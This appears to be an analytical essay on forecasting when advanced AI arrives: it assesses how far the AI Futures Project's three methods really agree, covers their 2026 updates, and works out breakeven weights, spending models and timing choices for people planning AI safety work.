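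Kokotajlo treated the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident than the mixture. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head, and the group had then calculated the results. This makes deliberate matching unlikely, but the same person still guessed the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that unconscious bias might have led the forecasters to confirm their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the results of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift numbers.

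The forecasters also influenced one another. Kokotajlo calculated a 3.6-month doubling time from Anthropic's surveys but deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt and used a different one. This delayed the simplified model's date by about six months, from late November 2027 to May 2028, so his uplift result partly reflects their views.

The methods share the same projection of effective compute, so an error in it affects all of them, just as Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress affected all six anchors. Suppose each method places the AC at 20 ECI points above today's level. At 15 points a year, they all give December 2027. If progress slows to 10 points a year, they still agree, but on August 2028. Halstead warned that the data behind the projection were rough and that the group had not updated them since December 2025.

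Some of the evidence also overlaps. Anthropic's staff surveys support the uplift estimates, and its sales support the revenue estimates. Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. A coding tool that makes programmers faster is likely to sell better, so uplift and revenue partly measure the same success.

Averaging the three methods' dates reduces error much less when the methods share errors. Suppose the error in each method's date has a standard deviation of 12 months. If the three errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average's error is about 7 months. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, it is about 11 months, hardly better than a single method.

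Close agreement is also more likely when errors are shared. If the errors are normally distributed, all three dates fall within six months of each other about 7% of the time when the errors are independent and about 29% of the time when their correlation is 0.8. Agreement this close is therefore some evidence that the methods are not independent. It was reasonable for Kokotajlo to become slightly more confident, but it would not have been reasonable to become much more confident.

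He also used a fourth check, which compares real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. To turn this pace into a date, they divided the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 by 0.75. This gives 28 months, so the AC would arrive around the end of July 2027. At 60% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in early 2028.

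Kokotajlo saw this result as further convergence. But he helped write the scenario, and the check assumes that its sequence of events is right apart from the speed. The check also includes uplift, which was much further behind the scenario than the other measures, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The date also depends on the milestone. At the same 75% pace, the superhuman coder, which appears in March 2027 in the scenario, would arrive in late October 2027.

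### Adjustments after mixing

All three forecasters adjusted the output of their weighted mixture to get their final forecast. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier because of the AI 2027 check. The other two made larger changes, mostly towards later dates.

Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance that no AC arrives before 2035. This is similar to adding a fourth component, with a weight of 11 to 14%, in which no AC arrives before then. Cotra's 10% for "more than all of these" had the same purpose, but she included it in her weights.

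Halstead expected delay mainly because of unknown problems and the possibility that AI's judgment and reliability would improve more slowly than its technical skill. His reasons to expect an earlier date included preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste (the ability to choose promising ideas) on tasks with checkable answers. He had also come to expect more spending on computing power than the model assumed.

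Lifland allowed for mistakes in the model because he had made a similar allowance in the AI 2027 forecast, and he now thinks his overall date in that forecast, which was later than the model's, looks more accurate. His allowance was smaller this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also expected a shortage of training data to cause some delay, since the model assumes that data will improve in step with algorithms.

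Reweighting the three methods cannot replace these adjustments, because all three share the structure that Lifland and Halstead doubted. A reader who changes the weights but keeps a forecaster's final adjustment assumes that the forecaster would have made the same adjustment under the new weights. That may be wrong if part of the adjustment corrected for one particular method.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention or other deliberate slowdowns. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, because the group's supplementary material had implied that they allowed for such delays, while some of the forecasters had assumed that they did not. Two days after the August update, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to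 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Removing the condition could change a forecast more than Halstead's adjustment did. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out an AC before January 2030, Halstead's 60% would become 0.75 × 60% = 45%, a fall of 15 percentage points.

### What readers can change on the model's website

The model's website starts with the uplift method. Readers can switch to the time-horizon or revenue method using a menu above the second graph, and can enter their own values for the model's parameters. The separate app lets them change only the three numbers in the simplified uplift calculation.

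Choosing one method from the menu gives it all the weight, so a reader who keeps the default setting sees the forecast based on uplift alone. To test other weights, the reader can note each method's probability for the same date and calculate the weighted average by hand.

The parameter controls are more useful for questions about shared inputs. A reader who doubts the projection of effective compute can change it and repeat the test with each method. If all three dates move together, disagreement about the projection matters more than disagreement about the weights.

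### The November update

Within three months, new evidence moved all three forecasts much more than any reweighting could have. METR investigated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the published report omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted them.

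In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing at about 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large in November 2026.

More weight on uplift would probably not have prevented this error. If the 4% came from Kokotajlo's weighted mixture, and uplift had more than a third of the weight, the uplift method gave the outcome less than a 12% chance. The forecasters considered changing both the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

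They responded partly by filtering the model's simulations, keeping only those that matched the estimated speed-up. Filtering is similar to updating a mixture's weights on new evidence, but it acts on every parameter at once. Because so few simulations matched, the result depends heavily on the extremes of the distributions the forecasters had chosen.

The November forecasts concern a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, so their dates are not directly comparable with those for the AC. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. The filtered model and several simpler extrapolations gave these dates:

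| Approach | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth of uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives a later date if its simulations must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. Lifland's median was previously about 2030, according to a statement of his that thezvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

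Most of these approaches rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is again weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent approaches would be. The forecasters called METR's report the biggest single influence on their new views, but its range is wide. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, progress at 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate implies an AI speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.6 times. thezvi agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

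In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes any use of benchmark trends. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He reports that the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

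Naam's evidence is mainly a reason to put less weight on time horizons, while METR's is a reason to expect faster progress under all three methods. A forecaster who accepts both could lower the weight on time horizons and still move the combined forecast earlier.

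## When a disagreement about weights changes a decision

The weight tests so far have measured how much a date or a probability moves. Someone choosing between two plans also has to decide what each plan would be worth under each component model. They can then calculate which disagreements about weights would change their choice.

### The breakeven weight for a choice

Suppose an option is worth u(t) if TAI arrives in year t. Its expected value under one model is the average of u(t) over that model's distribution, including any probability that TAI never arrives. Because a mixture averages the models' probabilities, the option's overall expected value is the same weighted average of its values under the separate models:

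V = w1·V1 + w2·V2 + ... + wn·Vn

With two models, this is a straight line in w, the weight on model i. Two options give two lines, which cross at most once unless they coincide. Let Di be the first option's expected value minus the second's if model i is right, and Dj the same difference if model j is right. The first option's overall advantage is wDi + (1 − w)Dj. Setting this to zero gives the breakeven weight:

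w* = Dj / (Dj − Di)

The result lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if each option is better under one of the models. If the same option is better under both, no weighting reverses the choice.

As before, model A spreads TAI's arrival evenly over 2027 to 2037, and model B spreads it evenly over 2030 to 2090. A long research programme is worth 10 units if TAI arrives after 2040 and nothing otherwise. A quick project is worth 4 units whenever TAI arrives. Under model A, TAI always arrives before 2040, so the programme is worth nothing, 4 units less than the project. Model B gives an 83.3% chance of arrival after 2040, so the programme is worth 8.33 units, 4.33 more than the project. The breakeven weight on model A is therefore 4.33/(4.33 + 4) = 0.52, and the programme is the better choice only if model A's weight is lower than that.

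| Weight on A | Combined median | Value of programme | Value of project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2060.0 | 8.3 | 4 | programme |
| 0.2 | 2052.5 | 6.7 | 4 | programme |
| 0.43 | 2037.4 | 4.8 | 4 | programme |
| 0.52 | 2035.7 | 4.0 | 4 | equal |
| 0.6 | 2034.8 | 3.3 | 4 | project |
| 1 | 2032.0 | 0 | 4 | project |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.43 moves the median 23 years earlier without changing the choice. The choice changes at 0.52, where another percentage point of weight moves the median by only about seven weeks. A reader who judged the importance of the weights by how far they move the median would therefore focus on the wrong part of the range.

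Near the breakeven weight, the two options are worth almost the same, so a small error in the weight causes only a small loss. Someone who uses a weight of 0.50 when the right one is 0.54 chooses the programme and loses 0.17 units. If the right weight were 0.9, the same choice would lose 3.2 units.

The breakeven also depends on the rule for combining the models. Under geometric pooling, any positive weight on model A makes the programme worthless, because A assigns zero probability to arrival after 2040. If the analyst averages dates instead, the programme remains the better choice until A's weight reaches 0.79.

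### The value of learning which model is right

The same payoffs give the value of settling the disagreement before choosing. With equal weights, the best choice is the programme, which has an expected value of 4.17 units. Someone who first learned which model was right would choose the project if it was A and the programme if it was B, for an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8.33 = 6.17 units. The information is therefore worth 2 units, almost half as much as the programme itself.

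The value of knowing which model is right peaks at 2.08 units when A's weight is at the breakeven, and falls to about 0.4 when the weight is 0.1 or 0.9. This knowledge is therefore most valuable to the people for whom a slightly wrong weight matters least. The options are about equally good for them on average, but which one is much better depends on which model is right.

Real research would give a less reliable answer. A study that identifies the right model 80% of the time is worth 1.17 units to someone who weights the models equally, but nothing to someone who starts with a weight of 0.1 on model A. For that person, a result in A's favour would raise the weight only to 0.31, and the programme would still be the better choice.

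### From arrival dates to a spending plan

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model that uses a distribution of AGI dates to calculate a yearly budget. In the model, a single funder controls all the money that the effective altruism movement has set aside for reducing AI risk, and each year divides it between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings.

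Savings grow by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Spending has diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more progress. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research loses value more slowly. The accumulated research and influence determine how prepared the funder is, and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of this preparedness. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

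U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work irrelevant.

For any fixed spending schedule, U is linear in p(t). So if p(t) is a mixture of several forecasts, the schedule's value is the weighted average of its values under each forecast, and any two schedules have a breakeven weight of the kind derived above.

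Cook and Corlouer compared forecasts with medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050 at three levels of difficulty, which correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance that AGI would go well if it arrived immediately. The next table shows average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030 under the best schedule, as a share of the funder's capital. The figures in brackets show how much that schedule improves U compared with spending a constant 4%.

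| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

The study's text is inconsistent about two of the hard cases. It also gives 6% for the 2040 median, and 6.5% or 9% for the 2050 median.

At the time, the movement was spending at most 3% a year, according to Cook and Corlouer. The best rate is above 3% in all nine cases. If the funder's prospects in each case improve steadily as spending rises to the best rate, any weighted average of those prospects also improves until spending reaches the lowest of the nine best rates. No weighting of the three forecasts would then justify staying at 3%, so people who disagreed about the dates could still have agreed to spend more.

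They would have disagreed about how much more. At medium difficulty, moving the median from 2040 to 2030 raises the best rate by 18 percentage points, while moving it from 2040 to 2050 lowers it by only two. A dispute over the weight on early dates therefore matters much more to this funder than one over the weight on late dates. The best rate depends on the length of the wait, which was about 8, 18 or 28 years from 2022. The same waits starting in late 2026 would end in 2034, 2044 and 2054.

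The recommended rate is also an incomplete guide to how much the choice of schedule matters, as the bracketed figures show. Spending changes most in the hard cases, from 5% to 35%, but following the best schedule there improves U by at most 12%, compared with 39% at medium difficulty with a 2030 median.

Averaging the rates in the table would not give the right budget for a funder who is unsure about the date, because the best schedule is not linear in the weights, even though each schedule's value is. An appendix added in November 2022 reports a search for a spending rule that does well overall when nearly all the model's inputs are drawn at random. The best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year. When the rate could change in 2030, the best rule was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. These figures, which come from a small number of samples, are below most of the rates in the table.

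### Whether to aim at early or late dates

People also have to decide which arrival date to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It considers each scenario's "leverage", the impact someone's work would have if that scenario occurred. The scenario's probability is a separate factor.

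The impact of work that reduces the risk of AI taking over is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future it protects. Forethought estimates that this future is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, mainly because a sudden early transition is more likely to concentrate power among a few people. It also estimates that the future in the 2035 scenario is worth 55 to 90% more than in the 2045 scenario, where authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence.

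Someone who expects to reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario must therefore reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have the same leverage. If the risk reduction is the same in both scenarios, aiming at 2027 is better only when that scenario has at least 57 to 60% of the two scenarios' combined probability. If the reduction would be twice as large in the 2027 scenario, 39 to 43% is enough.

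The breakeven differs from person to person because people differ in how much they can reduce risk. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well have the most leverage in the 2027 scenario. Funders may have more in the 2035 scenario, because it takes time to build organisations that can use large sums and a slower transition might let them pay for AI researchers. A researcher and a funder with identical forecasts could therefore reasonably prepare for different dates.

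Qureshi (2026) reports similar advice from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd describes three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argues that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest one, since a new graduate and a senior official have very different opportunities to help.

### Which summary of the forecast to use

The choice between the programme and the project depends on one number, the probability of arrival after 2040. Karnofsky's bounding argument likewise needed only the probabilities at a few dates. A funder using Cook and Corlouer's model needs the whole probability curve, because the chance of success changes every year. The median alone would be enough only if the options' values depended on the arrival date in a particular way, which is rare.

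The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update prompted a discussion of how to measure disagreement between forecasts. A reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks were not converging. The ratio of the times remaining until those dates had grown over the previous two years.

Lifland replied that the ratio was a poor measure of how differently the two of them should act. If one median were a day away and the other ten days away, the ratio would be ten, but the forecasts would have very similar practical implications. He did not think the difference in years was right either. He thought the implications of medians 0.5 and 1.5 years away differed more than those of medians 10.5 and 11.5 years away (he wrote 1.5 for the last figure, evidently a slip). He wanted a measure somewhere between the ratio and the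 difference, and agreed that the lasting gap was somewhat concerning.

One formula that fits his examples adds a fixed time to both waits before taking their ratio. With one year added, the ratio is 1.02 for waits of one day and ten days, 1.67 for 0.5 and 1.5 years, and 1.09 for 10.5 and 11.5 years. The added year could represent how long it takes to do anything useful.

No formula based only on medians can work for every decision. Suppose two people are each nearly certain of their own date and are considering a project that takes one year. They disagree about whether it will finish before AI arrives if their dates are 0.5 and 1.5 years away, but not if the dates are 10.5 and 11.5 years away. If the project takes eleven years, they disagree only with the later pair of dates.

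Measuring a disagreement by how much each person would expect to lose by following the other's choice avoids this problem. In the programme-or-project example, two people who give model A weights of 0 and 0.43 have medians 23 years apart, but they would lose nothing because they make the same choice. With weights of 0.45 and 0.6, their medians are less than two years apart, but each would expect to lose about 0.6 or 0.7 units.

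Kokotajlo and Lifland's August forecasts for the Automated Coder also show that whether a disagreement matters depends on the decision. Their 10% dates are close together, so they have little reason to disagree about emergency measures that must be ready before any serious chance of arrival. They have more reason to disagree about a ten-year training plan, because Kokotajlo gave more than a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before the plan finished, while Lifland's forecast put that chance between 50% and 90%.

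### Planning across a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that most people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates rather than just for early or late arrival. He thinks well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and most of them give wide ranges themselves. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He suggests that a mix of the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave in 2023 would be a reasonable choice for a reader.

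Ord divided one of Kokotajlo's distributions by American presidential terms to show how much a single date leaves out. It gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

Ord also considered whether to write another book. He had once thought it was too late, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so a book would keep 80% of the value it would have had without that risk.

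The same reasoning gives a breakeven value for a project that would be worthless once AI arrives. If the chance of arrival before the project pays off is p, its value if it pays off in time must exceed 1/(1 − p) times that of an immediate alternative. That ratio is 1.25 when p is 20% and 2 when p is 50%. Two people with those forecasts disagree about writing the book only if its value, assuming it comes out in time, is between 1.25 and 2 times that of the alternative. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time.

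That guess also allows for the fact that fewer people are working on AI safety and governance now than probably will be later, which makes each person's work worth more today. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Ord argues that governments and academics should do more to prepare for early arrival, but that people who already specialise in the subject may be concentrating too heavily on that scenario. He does not conclude that everyone should work on slow projects. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord wants people to specialise in different horizons within a balanced portfolio, and summarises the mistake as treating one's chosen horizon as certain.

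Splitting a budget also reduces the loss from getting the weights wrong. Suppose a funder can divide the money between the programme and the project, and each one's value grows with the square root of its share. The best share for the programme is then a²/(a² + b²), where a and b are the expected values of the programme and the project if each gets the whole budget. With a weight of 0.4 on model A, the programme should get 61% of the money, and with a weight of 0.6 it should get 41%. A funder who uses 0.4 when 0.6 is right gets about 2% less expected value than the best split would give, whereas the same mistake loses 17% if the whole budget must go to one option.

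Splitting the budget also makes the decision sensitive to any change in the weights. Raising model A's weight from 0 to 0.43 left the either-or choice unchanged, but it lowers the programme's share of a split budget from 81% to 59%. Disagreements about weights affect more decisions when resources can be split, but each disagreement matters less.

A reader commenting on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* objected that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI arrives early. This would favour the quick project. If it were worth 6 units instead of 4 when TAI arrives after 2040, the breakeven weight on model A would fall from 0.52 to 0.40. But the reader acknowledged that work on improving the long-run future, as opposed to preventing takeover, may have more leverage if AI arrives late.

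### Are payoffs any more certain than weights?

Calculating a breakeven weight may only move the disagreement from the weights to the payoffs. Nobody knows that the research programme is worth 10 units, and changing the payoffs can matter as much as changing the weights. The breakeven weight rises to 0.64 if the quick project is worth 3 units instead of 4, and falls to 0.40 if it is worth 5.

Spending models give this objection considerable support. Cook and Corlouer list about 40 inputs that the user can set. Cook, who estimated them, says he thought about each for at least five minutes but sometimes no longer. He derived the funder's starting capital of $4 billion from a total of about $32 billion for the whole movement. More than half of that total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. With a tenth of the starting capital, the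 best strategy in the model is to save first and spend later.

Some settings reverse the usual effect of the dates. Saving can still be best with a median of 2030 if success is very unlikely now but would become much more likely after a few decades of work. Spending quickly can be best with a median of 2050 if research cannot replace influence and influence will soon become expensive. The direction of an input's effect can also be unclear. The main analysis found that expecting a clear warning shortly before AGI raises the best spending rate, while the November appendix says that leaving out such a warning would probably raise it.

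A reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2% discount rate was much too high for risks unrelated to AI. In the simpler model behind *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with early AGI dates. The two models likely differ in part because money left over after AGI still has value in the simpler one, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance of success. The choice of spending model could therefore affect spending decisions more than the choice of forecast.

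The forecasts of Epoch AI's eight staff members can show how the two kinds of disagreement compare. Suppose the research programme is worth 10 units if TAI arrives after 2050 and nothing otherwise. The table uses the 2050 probabilities computed earlier from each person's weights.

| Value of quick project | Respondents who should choose the programme |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 of 8 |
| 6 | 7 of 8 |
| 7 | 5 of 8 |
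| 8 | 1 of 8 |

If the project is worth 4 units, all eight should make the same choice despite their different weights. The human judgments, which together gave 57% by 2050, lead to that choice too. Doubling the project's value changes the choice for seven of the eight. The decision-maker's choice of weights matters much only in the middle of the table.

The test therefore depends on the payoffs, but that is not a reason to abandon it, because anyone who chooses the programme without doing the calculation is still acting as if its payoff were high enough. If two people write down their numbers for both dates and payoffs, they can find out which they disagree about and so what kind of evidence they need. The test can also show that neither disagreement affects the decision. In the original example, the project would be the better choice under both models if it were worth more than 8.33 units.

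When the payoffs are very uncertain, an analyst should report a breakeven weight for each plausible set of payoffs. If those breakeven weights cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, more work on the models' weights will not help until someone has narrowed down the payoffs.

### Choices that can wait or be reversed

The programme-or-project example assumes a single, permanent choice, but a student can leave a PhD early and a funder can hold some money back. People who rely on a breakeven calculated for a permanent choice may therefore commit when they do not have to.

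The calculation can include waiting as a third option. Suppose that, for 1 unit, someone can keep both options open until it becomes clear which model is right. Waiting is then worth 7.33 − 4.33w, where w is the weight on model A, and it is the best choice when w is between 0.25 and 0.77. The person should start the programme immediately if w is below that range and do the project if it is above. People with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, who disagreed about the permanent choice, now agree to wait.

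But waiting is worth this much only if the answer comes in time to use it. Ord argues that the uncertainty about transformative AI will probably last until the event is close, when only crude responses are possible. In the example, someone who starts with equal weights and waits until 2032 faces a 27% chance that TAI arrives by then. If it doesn't, the weight on model A falls only from 0.5 to 0.34.

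The evidence is also more useful to people who prepared for early arrival, because they can change plans as years pass without TAI. Those who prepared for late arrival cannot recover the lost time once TAI is here. An estimate of the value of waiting should include this asymmetry, which favours doing some of the preparation for early arrival first.

### Weights chosen to fit the decision

Publishing a breakeven weight lets people see which weight would justify the choice they already prefer. Someone who wants to run the research programme and sees that the decision changes at 0.52 can report a weight of 0.5 on model A, and nobody could show that this is dishonest. The critic of Cotra's spreadsheet made a similar complaint about users who start with a date and work backwards. The temptation is stronger when the weight determines a decision, because money or a career may depend on it.

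Ord warns of the same behaviour in government. He expects that many ministers, when they hear that AI arrival dates are uncertain, will adopt whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't erupt.

The simplest safeguard is to record the weights before anyone calculates what they imply. The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried to do this when they chose their inputs. Another safeguard is to use weights that people stated for a different purpose. Epoch AI's staff rated the models for a literature review, so they had no reason to favour a particular spending plan.

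Neither safeguard is complete, because people who have worked on a subject for years can often guess which weights support their plans. Someone who has committed to a weight can also manipulate the payoffs by adjusting the value they assign to the programme. A decision-maker can reduce this risk by having different people set the weights and the payoffs, and by collecting both before revealing the breakeven.
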